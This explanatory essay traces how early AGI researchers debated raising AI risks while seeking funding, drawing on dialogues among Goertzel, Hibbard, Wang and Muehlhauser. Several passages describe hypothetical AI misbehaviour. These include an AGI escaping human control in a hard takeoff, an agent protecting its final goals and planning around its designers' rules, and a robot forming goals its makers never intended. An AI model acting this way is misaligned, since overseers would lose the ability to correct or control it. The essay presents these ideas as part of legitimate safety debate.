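# Whether to discuss AI risks while AGI research is young and still seeking money

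## Early AGI research and how it was paid for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work. In the 2000s and early 2010s, a small group of researchers tried to build AGI and to find money for the work. Many of them thought it could also do enormous harm, including human extinction. They disagreed about how much of this to say in public while their field was young, poor and widely disbelieved. In particular, they disagreed about whether safety discussion (public or professional talk about how AI could do serious harm) belonged in promotional talk (the lectures, articles, interviews and pitches with which researchers sought interest, staff or money for AGI). The disagreement has continued even though the field is no longer poor. Some companies now raise very large sums for AGI while telling investors in writing that the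 technology may endanger humanity.

### A goal that most of the field had dropped

Human-level machines were the original aim of AI research. *Eye on the Prize* (Nilsson, 1995) recounts how the field moved from general problem-solving programs towards "performance programs", each highly competent in one limited area. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, said AI became an industrial technology with limited goals in the 1970s. In lecture slides, McCarthy (2004) doubted that much of the research aimed at short-term payoff was on any path to human-level AI, and added that the researchers did not claim it was.

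Ben Goertzel, who did much to revive the old goal, took his doctorate in mathematics because the work of AI departments had little to do with what he privately called "real AI". Around 2002, he and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which he knew would offend people working on other kinds of AI. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls emailing friends for a better title and getting "artificial general intelligence" from Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him. He later learned that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the phrase in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks.

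The definition of AGI has stayed fairly stable. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) describes it as a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks, unlike systems that solve only narrow sets of tasks. The people who took up the term shared this goal but little else. Some worked from logic, others from the mathematics of prediction or from models of human cognition, and Goertzel deliberately kept the community neutral between these approaches.

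Many more researchers were interested in building AGI than admitted it. In an interview with Muehlhauser from around 2013, Goertzel said he discovered at the AGI community's first workshop, in 2006, how many AI researchers were hiding AGI interests, and even AGI projects, for fear of their reputations. This bears on the dispute about warnings, because anyone warning of danger from AGI first had to assert that AGI was feasible, and that assertion alone could damage a researcher's reputation. Within the AGI community, the assertion was ordinary. Everitt and colleagues cite a survey of 21 people at the 2009 AGI conference whose median date for superhuman AGI was 2045.

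### The people and their organisations

Goertzel ran a 45-person AGI research team at Webmind, a New York company, until 2001. He then led Novamente, a firm that earned its money from applied AI contracts, and OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI from software that Novamente released. He also chaired the AGI conferences. His friend and colleague Pei Wang ran the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, which started in 2008. Legg, who had worked at Webmind, later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote about how to make intelligent machines safe and argued that governments should regulate them.

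The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was a small nonprofit named after "the singularity", which for its staff meant the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. Its best-known researcher was Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Luke Muehlhauser was its executive director by January 2012. Its staff worried most about a hard takeoff, a very fast rise from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, which would leave people no time to correct mistakes. They regarded this as an existential risk, one that could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. Their proposed solution was Friendly AI, an AGI designed to keep goals that are good for people.

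The Institute also aimed to build the world's first AGI, and to make it Friendly, according to Emerson (2004) in the Institute's newsletter, *The SIAI Voice*. The newsletter also set out a policy of not starting any project with a major potential for existential risk until someone had proved that the net result would be good for all of humanity. Goertzel and the Institute therefore both wanted to build AGI, but disagreed about what had to be done first.

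Goertzel (2010) writes in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* that the Institute and Novamente jointly provided the seed money for OpenCog in 2008. While the funding lasted, he held the title of Director of Research at the Institute, though he directed only OpenCog there. The arrangement faded after Michael Vassar succeeded Tyler Emerson as the Institute's leader. Once the Institute decided that OpenCog was outside its focus, Goertzel gave up the title and stayed on as an adviser. He and Vassar still served together on the board of Humanity+, a futurist nonprofit with its own magazine, *H+*, and Goertzel spoke at the Singularity Summits, the Institute's public conferences. He could attack the Institute's central claim in this post and remain its adviser, which suggests that this world was small and familiar.

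### Very little money

The 2004 newsletter listed gifts to the Institute for March and April that came to roughly $9,000, most of it from two donors. Three supporters were giving $10 a month. The Institute was also looking for people to match donations up to $10,000, all of which would go towards a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. Seven years later it still had far less money than its plans required. Its representatives told GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, that they were laying the groundwork for a Friendly AI project which, with the right team, could cost several million dollars a year.

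Goertzel had more to show and was also short of money. In October 2010 he estimated that reasonably fast progress would take 33 people: ten to work on the AI itself, five to make the software run efficiently across many machines, five for robotics, five for the virtual world in which the system would learn, and eight testers, managers and other support staff. At $130,000 each, they would cost about $4.3 million a year, which he rounded up to $5 million to include hardware and an office. Five years of work would cost $25 million in an American city with moderate costs, $35 million in Silicon Valley, and perhaps $10 million abroad with mostly local staff. He hoped the result would be an "AGI toddler", a system with something like a young child's general abilities, in a robot or a virtual world, that could serve as a platform for further work.

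He had near-certain funding for a handful of people for two years, some graduate students at Xiamen University in China, and whatever OpenCog improvements Novamente could fit into its contracts. He estimated that his team had implemented about 40% of the design, but they had chosen those parts largely for their use to paying clients, and a partial implementation does not provide a proportional share of the full design's intelligence.

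Goertzel had spoken to several people rich enough to fund the whole project. He said they liked it but held back because they doubted it would work. An expert at the local university would tell them that human-level AI was centuries off. Even the optimistic futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted it for 2029, so an investor who believed him could wait until about 2025 before taking an interest. Goertzel concluded that only a striking demonstration, an "AGI Sputnik", would change their minds, but he needed money to build one. If he was right about these people, AGI lacked funds in 2010 mainly because investors doubted it would work, rather than because they feared it. However, this is the account of a disappointed fundraiser, and it cannot show how the same people would have reacted to a pitch that focused on extinction.

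The shortage of money also shaped the AGI community. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that a main goal in building it was to make it easier to attract money or volunteers to his own projects. In 2005 he asked Bruce Klein, a futurist interested mainly in human immortality, to find investors. Klein failed to find any and decided that they should first make AGI in general better known. That decision led to the 2006 workshop in Bethesda, Maryland. Entry was free, and the two men, chiefly Klein, covered the costs from their own limited funds. The yearly conferences grew out of this workshop. They were scientific meetings, and participants thought them good, but they were also promotional from the beginning, so the organisers were bound to care what people said there about danger.

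The Institute had the opposite incentive. It sought donations by arguing that AGI would be dangerous without Yudkowsky's theory, while Goertzel sought investment by arguing that AGI was feasible and would do great good. Yudkowsky and Goertzel may both have been sincere, but each had a financial reason to prefer his own account of the technology.

### Where they argued

Much of the argument took place on mailing lists with overlapping readers. SL4 was for discussing the singularity, and the AGI list was for AGI researchers. In *Artificial General Intelligence 2008 Conference*, Goertzel (2007) announced the first full AGI conference to SL4's readers. Hibbard (2006) sent *Two draft papers*, a reply to Yudkowsky, to four lists at once.

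In May 2003, *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) complained that the Institute had left politics out. Hibbard argued that corporations and governments would own the most powerful AIs and build in their own values, which were profit for corporations and political and military power for governments. He thought only a strong public movement for regulation could force them to protect everyone's interests. *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Yudkowsky, 2003) replied within a day that few people want to destroy the world and that the problem was people doing it by accident. Yudkowsky knew of no guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the subject well enough to have written the guidelines themselves.

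If the danger is ignorant builders, a warning has to reach the few people who might build AGI, but if the danger is the owners' interests, it has to reach voters. *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) quotes Goertzel, who traced the disagreement to the speed of takeoff. A soft takeoff, in which true AI arrives gradually, leaves time for regulation and careful peer review, while a hard takeoff does not. He guessed that takeoff would be "semi-hard", which he did not find very reassuring.

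The conferences also covered risk, although separately. AGI-08 (2008) drew more than 130 people to Memphis, and over 60 attended a workshop afterwards on the social, ethical and futurological implications of AGI. The workshop's organisers said that earlier discussion of these matters was not always well informed about the science, and they wanted a discussion that took full account of it. Hugo de Garis spoke on "The Artilect War", his forecast of a conflict over godlike machines, and Steve Omohundro on the drives that he expected almost any advanced AI to develop. AGI-09's *Conference Schedule* listed a talk entitled "Unethical but Rule-Bound Robots Would Kill Us All" and a panel on hard takeoff. These programmes count against the claim that the early AGI community refused to discuss danger, but they do not show what the same people told investors.

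The subject was little known outside these circles. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, said in a discussion with Karnofsky about the Institute's work that it was the first group to bring the problem to his attention, and that the AI developers he talked to were not necessarily aware of the problem (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011).

Most of these exchanges were about what AI would do and who should control it; fewer dealt with promotion. Hibbard (2006), in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, objected that the coming Summit had no speaker in favour of regulation. Five years later, *Self-improving AGI* (2011) directly addressed whether to discuss the dangers openly, in a thread on LessWrong, a discussion site with close ties to the Institute. It argued that open discussion was harmless for the time being, because outsiders thought AGI was science fiction and the discussion attracted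 useful people and funding. It suggested that keeping a low profile might be wiser in a decade or so, when the public could see that AGI was possible. One reply was that a project that hid its real expectations would lose trust as soon as anyone suspected this, and that secrecy would leave fewer people to find mistakes in the code.

### Talking, researching and slowing down

The parties often treated three separate questions as one: whether to talk about the risks, whether to do research on making AGI safe, and whether to slow the work that makes AI more capable. Hibbard supported the first two but did not want to slow the work yet. He wanted the public to hear about the dangers, and thought that meetings like the Summit should help educate people about the choices ahead. In his own safety research, he proposed that machines learn to value human happiness by recognizing it in faces, voices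 and body language. He opposed a ban on AI, and in 2003 he wrote that regulation would be "counter-productive" while nothing approached real intelligence, which he thought was decades away.

To a researcher looking for funds, a warning about AGI could sound like a demand to stop. After Goertzel published his estimate of what OpenCog needed, readers influenced by the Institute told him they hoped the project would fail, and one was glad that it lacked the money. Goertzel, who disagreed with the Institute about the danger, wrote that anyone who fully accepted its view should neither work on practical AGI projects nor publish theory on how to build AGI. Yet the two camps agreed on a good deal. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) began with a list of shared views, including that AGI was likely within the century and a potential existential risk, and that humanity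 was unlikely to halt technological progress voluntarily.

People still disagreed about what to say about the risks, and when. Some argued that risks should be part of the public account of AGI from the start, including while researchers are raising money. Others, including Goertzel and Wang, argued for waiting, because useful discussion of the dangers would require a better understanding of the systems first. Legg made a related proposal in 2009. Some also argued that warnings do harm, a view that is compatible with believing the dangers are real.

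People disagreed on four points. The first was whether promoting AGI research without mentioning its risks encourages wishful thinking. The second was whether anyone can usefully discuss a danger before the systems exist, and whether waiting uses up the time needed to prepare for it. The third was whether talk of danger drives investors away. The fourth was whether the public trusts researchers more or less when they talk about the danger themselves.

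## The case for raising risks from the start

In April 2012, Muehlhauser asked Hibbard how to reduce the political dangers of AI. Hibbard replied that he wanted more AI experts to speak publicly about those dangers. When experts reach a mass audience, such as on television, they often describe AI's benefits and leave out the risks. The exchange appears in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012), a series of messages the two wrote between April and July.

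Hibbard had already made the complaint in an article for *H+ Magazine*, and he also submitted an op-ed on it to the *New York Times* in August 2010. The op-ed, *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (Hibbard, 2010), quoted his three examples. In a 2009 interim report, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society for AI researchers, had suggested telling outsiders about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". Kurzweil had written in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* that AI would reflect our values because it would be embedded in our bodies and brains. The technologist Jaron Lanier had called technology "essentially a form of service" in a 2010 *New York Times* op-ed. Hibbard agreed that intelligent machines would serve humans, but doubted that they would serve all humans.

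The charge was only partly fair. The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported general scepticism about a large-scale loss of control in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. But they also reported that another subgroup had discussed how hostile governments and others might use AI for malicious purposes, and that panelists wanted research on this before any such attack occurred. Kurzweil had not ignored danger either. Hibbard's *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* quoted Kurzweil as writing that no purely technical strategy could contain a pathological strong AI. Hibbard objected that Kurzweil did not conclude that society should regulate AI as it regulates other dangerous technologies. The extracts from Lanier's op-ed in Bownds (2010) show that he was mainly criticising the habit of mixing religious ideas with technology.

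These texts show how prominent people described AI to the public. None was a pitch for money, so anyone who argues for speaking early has to extend Hibbard's complaint from public talk to fundraising.

### Technical risk and political risk

Hibbard thought the experts discounted the danger because they considered only what he and Muehlhauser called the technical risk, that AI escapes all human control. He thought the political risk, that AI enables a small group of people to dominate everyone else, was larger. He said in *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Muehlhauser (2015), that he had held this view since his first paper on the subject in 2001.

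The technical risk is hard to argue about without knowing what the machine will be like. For example, Hibbard and Muehlhauser spent most of their 2012 dialogue on whether designers could get a machine to adopt human values. Hibbard argued that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn what people value, and that nearly everyone ranks human extinction among the worst outcomes. Muehlhauser replied that being able to learn human values does not give a machine any motive to act on them. They did not settle the question. Hibbard said he had no proof of a solution and attributed their different assessments to different intuitions.

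The argument for political risk needs fewer assumptions. It assumes only that AGI can do most work, including military work, better or more cheaply than people can, and that somebody owns it. The owner then depends much less on workers and soldiers, whose cooperation rulers have always needed. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005) added that a person can know roughly 200 people well, whereas a sufficiently intelligent machine could know everyone and use this to predict and manipulate markets and politics. Hibbard's *Open Source AI*, a 2008 workshop paper, compared AI with nuclear and biological weapons. Elites have a reason not to use those weapons, because they would destroy productive capacity and lose their legitimacy. Selfish use of AI would destroy no productive capacity and would increase the elite's power. Hibbard's *The End of Rough Equality of Intelligence*,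 from the 2011 AGI conference, described a feedback loop in which wealth buys intelligence and intelligence earns more wealth. All these arguments apply equally to an AGI that works by logic and to one that learns from data.

However, the size of the political risk depends on facts that nobody knew at the time. If AGI is cheap to run, many groups may have it, and if one project gets far ahead of the rest, its owners may have no rivals. A hard takeoff, as Hibbard conceded in 2005, might leave voters no time to agree on a policy. People could therefore identify the political risk early and discuss it sensibly, but they could not estimate it well. Wood (2025) still distinguishes political from technical risk in *The Oligarch Control Problem*, arguing that control of near-AGI systems by a few people deserves as much attention as the problem of controlling the AI itself.

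Hibbard's remedy, already set out in *Public Education and Control* (Hibbard, 2002), was to educate the public so that it could assert control over the design of AI. He wanted to start early because, he argued in 2005, lobbyists for special interests usually determine policy when the public is not engaged. He expected the fight over AI to become loud once the stakes were obvious, and called his own time a "thoughtful and relaxed setting" for the discussion. In 2015 he illustrated the danger of waiting with two American banking laws, the 37-page Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 and the 848-page Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. He attributed the growing complexity of such laws to the firms they regulate, and expected AI companies to complicate regulation in the same way, with more lawyers and with help from AI.

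### The argument in steps

The wider case for speaking early, which covers investors and staff as well as voters, has four premises:

1. Promotional talk shapes who joins a project, who pays for it and what they expect from it.
2. When promotional talk omits a risk, the people who plan the work are unlikely to reserve money, staff or time for dealing with it.
3. Once founders have taken money and hired staff on one understanding, they find it hard to change the terms.
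4. The possible harm is serious enough to justify the cost of mentioning it.

The conclusion is that researchers should state the risks before anyone commits money. The claims about promotion, budgets and early commitments are empirical, so evidence could disprove them. The claim about seriousness combines an estimate of how likely disaster is with a value judgement about how much people should give up to avoid a risk of that size.

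When Muehlhauser told Hibbard that the Singularity Institute's biggest problem was a lack of good safety researchers, Hibbard predicted that young researchers and funding agencies would take an interest in AGI safety if more experts spoke about the risks. Tallinn's case fits this prediction, since he first heard of the problem from the Institute, but it only shows that a warning can attract a supporter. It doesn't show whether silence distorts the expectations of people who join or fund the research. That depends partly on the experimental evidence about wishful thinking, the tendency to judge an outcome more likely because one wants it.

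The claim about budgets starts from the cost of safety. Hibbard acknowledged in the 2015 interview that research on safe AI complicates the task of creating AI by adding requirements. If nobody mentions those requirements when the budget is drawn up, the money for them has to come out of something else later. Goertzel's 2010 staffing plan for OpenCog had no posts for safety research, which fits his preference for waiting. In FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?*, Nate Soares, then the executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained of the same imbalance across the whole field, where billions of dollars a year go into making AI more capable and very little time goes into safety. He added that he was not asking anyone to stop.

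These examples show low spending on safety, but they do not show that silence caused it. Developers can know about a risk and still decline to pay for reducing it, so mentioning a risk may be necessary to get money for it but is clearly not enough. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists the common objection that safety work adds overhead, which would let less careful groups reach human-level AI faster and more cheaply.

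The claim about early commitments rests mostly on reasoning. New terms usually need the consent of people who gave money under the old ones and may lose from the change. Employees who joined for rapid progress may resist a slower plan. Opinions can also become harder to change. Yampolskiy argues that people whose careers, funding and stock options depend on unobstructed AI development find it very difficult to accept that their product may be unsafe.

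One well-known deal counts against a strict version of this claim. According to *Superintelligence FAQ*, an online introduction to the subject, DeepMind sold itself to Google for $400 million on the condition that Google promise to set up an AI ethics board. DeepMind got this promise long after it had first taken investors' money, so founders can evidently get safety terms late if a buyer badly wants what they have. But a promise to create a board is weak unless the board has the power to stop something.

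### Why the fundraising period is special

Before founders take any money, they can choose their investors and a legal form, such as an ordinary company, a nonprofit or a company controlled by a nonprofit. They can also write safety terms into the founding documents while nobody has a financial reason to object. Investors who learn of the danger at this stage can decline without losing money, whereas those who learn of it after investing can only refuse to invest more.

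This freedom is worth less to founders whom nobody wants to fund. Goertzel could hardly pick among investors. A founder like him could choose a legal form but had little power to bargain over anything an investor disliked.

In a hypothetical example, two founders start a company to build AGI and believe that a successful system could do serious harm. They want to spend a fifth of the money they raise on safety research and give an outside reviewer the power to delay a release. Each share carries one vote, and changing the company's charter takes two-thirds of the votes. For simplicity, employees hold no shares.

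In one version, the founders put both terms in the charter and explain the danger to ten investors before the first round of funding. Six decline to invest. The other four offer a total of $3 million for 25% of the company, though the founders had hoped for $4 million for 20%. The founders accept and set aside $600,000 for safety research. New investors, who have all read the charter, later buy 25% of the company in a second round and 30% in a third. The founders then own about 39% and the investors about 61%. Removing the safety terms takes two-thirds of the votes, so even if all the investors agree, they cannot do it without the founders.

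In the other version, the founders do not mention the danger until after the third round. They get their $4 million for 20%, and the later rounds go as before, so they end up with 42%. They then ask for the same two terms. To reach two-thirds of the votes, they must win over investors who hold more than two-fifths of the outside shares. If the third round raised $100 million, they are asking these investors to move $20 million out of a plan they have already funded and to let an outsider delay the product. Some may also feel that the founders misled them. The founders own slightly more of the company than in the first version but have much less power over its safety policy.

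The result assumes that changing the charter takes a two-thirds vote and that four investors stay. If a simple majority were enough, the investors in the first version could use their 61% to remove the safety terms, so telling investors early protects those terms only if the founders also make them hard to remove. If all ten investors had left, the founders would have had a careful charter but no money, and a rival who kept quiet might have raised the funds instead. Because the example is invented, evidence from real investors is needed to learn how they react to such news.

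### Persuading researchers and owning the risks

Muehlhauser cared more about reaching researchers than voters. He doubted that the public could make wise decisions with such complex information, and suspected that intelligent, well-educated experts might do no better. But he thought a few people did the most promising AGI work, and that convincing them that AGI progress only shortened the time humanity had to solve very hard safety problems might delay key insights by years or decades. He compared this with general relativity, which someone else would have discovered without Einstein, though perhaps decades later.

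He offered precedents for such changes of mind. Joseph Rotblat resigned from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, for reasons of conscience. Leo Szilard moved from physics to molecular biology after realising the horror of atomic weapons. Yudkowsky once wanted to bring about the singularity as fast as possible, then reversed his position. These cases show that individual scientists change course, but they are weak evidence that a field slows down as a result, because the Manhattan Project completed the bomb without Rotblat. Hibbard thought deceleration was impossible because businesses, investors, politicians and armies stood to gain so much from AI.

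Muehlhauser's plan could work only while a few researchers mattered that much, which is a reason to speak early. But a private conversation with each of them would be enough for his purpose, whereas Hibbard's political movement needed a mass audience.

The field was rich by 2019, when the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that "the AI community must own the risks and work to mitigate them". His article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, was based on his book *Human Compatible*. He complained that well-known researchers had put great effort into denying the problem, some even by claiming that their field would never achieve superhuman AI. He suspected tribalism, an instinct to defend AI against anything that looked like an attack.

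Russell argued that safety is part of the engineering. He wanted researchers to replace what he called the standard model of AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that people have specified, because people cannot specify their objectives completely and correctly. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, had said that arguing against AI meant arguing against safer cars and better medical diagnosis. Russell found it bizarre to treat anyone who mentions risks as an opponent of AI, and replied that there will be no benefits if developers fail to reduce the risks, citing the decline of nuclear power after its accidents. His argument does not depend on a company's stage of funding, but if safety is part of making the product work, a founder can present it to investors as an ordinary cost of development.

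### Warning about a machine that nobody can describe

A researcher who warns about AGI before it exists may have to guess what it will be like. The computer scientist Michael Littman, whom Muehlhauser quoted in the 2015 interview, compared proposing specific mechanisms against the threat to engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars. Hibbard replied that people were already working hard on AI and could anticipate some of its dangers from its basic properties. The first car designers probably knew that a car would carry people at speed, along with a concentrated source of energy. They also knew from carriage accidents that speed injures people, and that such fuel can burn or explode. Hibbard argued that people can similarly foresee that an AI that serves them well will have to know a great deal about each of them, and that they will not be able to monitor everything it does.

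A warning that depends on guesses about dates or the pace of progress can still lose its credibility when a guess proves wrong, or lead people to prepare for the wrong danger. Hibbard bet in 1983 that a computer would beat the world Go champion by 2013, and lost. He concluded that predictions about dates require humility. His 2008 paper had nevertheless assured readers that progress up to human-level AI would be gradual and would give the public "plenty of time" to get used to less capable systems.

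Those who favour speaking early can answer that they can state a risk together with its uncertainty. MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* declines to forecast when advanced AI will arrive or whether the outcome will be good, and looks instead for ways to improve the odds. Russell took a similar position in January 2016 (Insurance Journal, 2016). He said that nobody could predict the speed of progress, because general intelligence might need only a few breakthroughs and breakthroughs are unpredictable. He did not think the risks were immediate, but he wanted work on control to start at once. Someone who speaks this way claims only that if machines more intelligent than people arrive, people may find them hard to control.

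Such a careful warning may have little effect, because a disaster of unknown probability at an unknown date gives an investor little to calculate with. The futurist David Wood noticed another problem in arguments on social media. In *Ostriches and AGI risks*, Wood (2023) suggests that people who hear about AGI risks but see no credible solution find the thought too horrible, decide that the risks are not real and mock anyone who raises them. Wood is a campaigner explaining why his opponents disagree with him, and he did not test his explanation. He advised giving everyday examples of what could go wrong and explaining credible solutions, but in the 2000s few people could have offered investors such solutions.

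But Littman objected to specific mechanisms, and founders can promise some things without them. The company in the example would not need to know how its AGI would work to reserve a fifth of its money for safety or let a reviewer delay a release. It would need to know much more to decide how its safety researchers should spend the money.

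## The case for waiting until the dangers are better understood

Supporters of waiting doubted that anyone around 2010 understood AGI well enough to make it safe, or even to judge how dangerous it would be, and they expected that understanding to come from building it. They differed over what should wait. Wang objected to slowing AGI research for the sake of safety, and expected that research to produce methods of making AGI safe. Goertzel wanted humanity to study simpler machines before deciding about superhuman ones, while Legg would have held back the main safety effort until some team was making serious progress. Littman thought serious study of AGI safety was futile until someone understood AGI.

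### An AGI that has to be educated

Muehlhauser first wrote to Hibbard in April 2012 and began an exchange with Wang the same month. He presented Wang with a recommendation from a paper he had written with his colleague Anna Salamon, that humanity should speed up research on AI safety and slow down research on AI capabilities so that the first superhuman AGI would be safe.

In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012), Wang called this recommendation wrong for four reasons. He argued that it rested on speculation about the kind of AGI people would build. He said that only actual research could show which kind was possible, and that banning research because of imaginary risks would damage humanity no less than risky research would. He thought an adaptive machine's good behaviour would result mainly from "proper education, not proper design". He also said that Yudkowsky's Friendly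 AI had serious conceptual problems, and that the AGI community had ignored it only because nobody had bothered to criticise it.

The argument about education follows from Wang's definition of intelligence as the ability to adapt with too little knowledge and too few resources. A system that is intelligent in this sense starts with some goals and uses its beliefs to derive further goals. Because its beliefs are incomplete and it cannot work everything out, the derived goals need not follow logically from the original ones, and they may conflict with each other. As the system gains experience, the derived goals can come to dominate its decisions.

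A household robot given the single goal of keeping a house tidy could notice that visitors leave a mess and form the goal of keeping them away. A robot with the same program in another house, where the owner praises it whenever it makes guests welcome, could form a different goal. To control which goals the robots form, their designers would have to control everything that happens to them, which Wang thought practically impossible.

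Wang compared the demand for a safe design to a demand that parents give birth only to babies who will never become criminals. He argued that upbringing matters more than design, especially in the early years, but that nobody can work out how to bring up a mind without understanding how it learns. He expected researchers to learn most of this by interacting with "baby AGIs", much as people learn to raise children. He therefore rejected the idea that researchers should work out how to make AGI safe before they work out how to build it.

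Even a good education would not guarantee safety. People disagree about what goals an AGI should have, and a well-meaning system can still cause damage through ignorance in a new situation. Designers could guarantee its behaviour by fixing its goals, knowledge and resources, but Wang thought the result would be an ordinary computer, not an intelligent one.

Muehlhauser replied to each of the four reasons. He answered the first by saying that he used "AGI" for any system at least as good as people at using resources efficiently to achieve goals in virtually all domains. That definition was broader than Wang's and included Wang's adaptive systems, so the warning did not depend on one speculative design. Wang thought the breadth was a weakness, because a definition that covers very different systems supports only trivial conclusions about them. He thought most of Muehlhauser's conclusions were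 about systems like AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, and had little to do with Wang's own design, NARS, or with most existing AGI projects.

Muehlhauser thought that at least one conclusion did hold across designs. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he argued that some intermediate goals are useful to almost any agent, whatever its final goals. One of them is to keep those final goals unchanged, since an agent that drops a goal will stop working towards it. An advanced AGI would therefore revise its intermediate goals as it learned but protect its final ones. If a superintelligent machine's only final goal were to play through *Super Mario Bros* within 30 minutes, people could be fairly confident that it would succeed, but not that they would like everything else it did on the way.

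Goertzel attacked the same argument that spring in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). He accepted that certain intermediate goals would help a wide range of agents, but not that the agents people actually build would be likely to pursue them. He thought this step assumed that something like natural selection would produce the agents, whereas engineers might design them carefully. Muehlhauser answered that the argument did not depend on selection, because an intelligent system makes plans, and a good planner will find whatever helps it, including ways around rules its designers impose.

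At root, Wang and Muehlhauser disagreed about whether an AGI would have stable final goals. If Wang was right that it would not, Muehlhauser's argument was much weaker. But Wang's alternative is not very reassuring, because it describes a powerful machine whose goals change in ways its makers cannot fully control. One reader who commented on the dialogue pointed out that people are often bad at raising children, and argued that Wang had given a strong reason not to fund safety research but no reason to keep funding capabilities research. Another reader answered that children on average grow up to be average people, and a third asked how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power.

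Muehlhauser conceded that Friendly AI looked impossible at present, but said that hard problems often look impossible until someone has a key insight, and that Friendly AI might be the only way to secure a good future. He also agreed with Wang that nobody knew enough about AGI safety to reach a sure conclusion. Muehlhauser saw this as a reason to do more safety research, while Wang thought the missing knowledge would come from research on all the related topics, including how to build AGI.

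Muehlhauser tested that principle with the H5N1 bird flu virus, which the virologist Ron Fouchier had altered. Muehlhauser asked whether humanity should work hard to make the virus even deadlier, on the grounds that safety comes from more research, though he added that he was not comparing AGI with a supervirus in general. Wang replied, without addressing the comparison, that nobody yet had the evidence or argument to ask others to slow their research for the sake of safety, although anyone was free to promote their own line of work and attract people to it.

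The comparison refutes the principle as a general rule, because research on a dangerous thing can make it more dangerous. It weakens Wang's view of AGI less, because virologists know what influenza does to people, while Wang complained that nobody had comparable knowledge about AGI.

But Wang did not think AGI was far off. In another interview, he gave even odds that by 2030 AI would be roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. On that estimate, researchers had less than two decades to build baby AGIs and learn how to educate them.

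### Whether any safety work can start early

Muehlhauser told Wang that people could work on most of the open problems in AI safety without knowing how to build an AGI. For example, people cannot tell a machine to do what humans want, partly because they do not know what that is. Philosophers could work on this problem immediately, as could AI researchers who study how machines can learn preferences.

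Littman doubted that such work would help. Yampolskiy quotes a 2015 interview in which Littman called it "futile" to study AGI safety seriously without an understanding of AGI. Safety has to be addressed in context, Littman said, and the context was "still absurdly speculative". In July 2017 he told jefftk, a blogger assessing the risk from superintelligence, that getting better at specifying what people care about was a great research problem (*Conversation with Michael Littman*, 2017). He was working on it because it would be useful straight away, but he did not count it as work on long-term safety, because nobody knew what AGI would look like. Littman and Muehlhauser could therefore have recommended much the same project, but they disagreed about whether anyone could tell in advance that it would help with AGI.

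Littman's deeper worry was that people concerned about AI risk were making deductions that were consistent with each other but that nobody had tested against the world. If researchers cannot tell whether such work is progress, he said, it probably isn't. Yampolskiy replies that being hard to predict does not make something impossible to prepare for, and cites the many publications on AI safety as evidence that the work is possible. The first reply is sound, but the second does not answer Littman. He knew that people were writing papers, and his question was how anyone could check that the papers would apply to a machine nobody had designed.

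Littman's argument depends on AGI being many breakthroughs away, as does Andrew Ng's comparison of worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A blogger asked Littman what people should work on if AGI needed only a lot more engineering on current techniques. Littman had trouble imagining this because it was so far from his own beliefs. He guessed that losing control of AI would still not be among the most urgent problems, but he was unsure. His objection therefore gives little guidance to anyone who thinks AGI is close.

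The same doubt affected funding. In 2011, Tallinn told Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell that he would like to see more tools for making AGI development safer, such as "tripwires", which an AGI would not notice and which would automatically shut it down if it behaved unexpectedly. Karnofsky compared this to designing Facebook before anyone used the internet, or even before anyone had built a computer. By both men's account, Tallinn granted the point but said that he was not approaching the problem as an ordinary technological challenge. He had already admitted that such tools were hard to value while nobody knew when they would be needed. A donor could accept everything Tallinn said about the danger and still reasonably decline to fund tripwires on these grounds.

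### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Goertzel, who was trying to build AGI himself, set out his view of what his own project should do in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He first argued against the Scary Idea, which he defined as the claim that progress towards advanced AGI, without a design for provably safe AGI, was highly likely to bring an involuntary end to the human race.

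He could not find a clear argument for this claim anywhere, so he constructed one from what people around the Institute had said and written. The wording was his own. The argument has four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could quickly develop values that show little or no respect for human ones.
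3. Once AGI reaches a certain level of intelligence, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless it starts from a provably Friendly design, a hard takeoff is highly likely to produce an AGI that does not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel agreed that the conclusion made sense if one accepted the premises. He found the first premise reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether broad intelligence tends to bring empathy with it. He rejected the second because human values have changed throughout history and already take many forms, which suggested to him that they are fairly robust.

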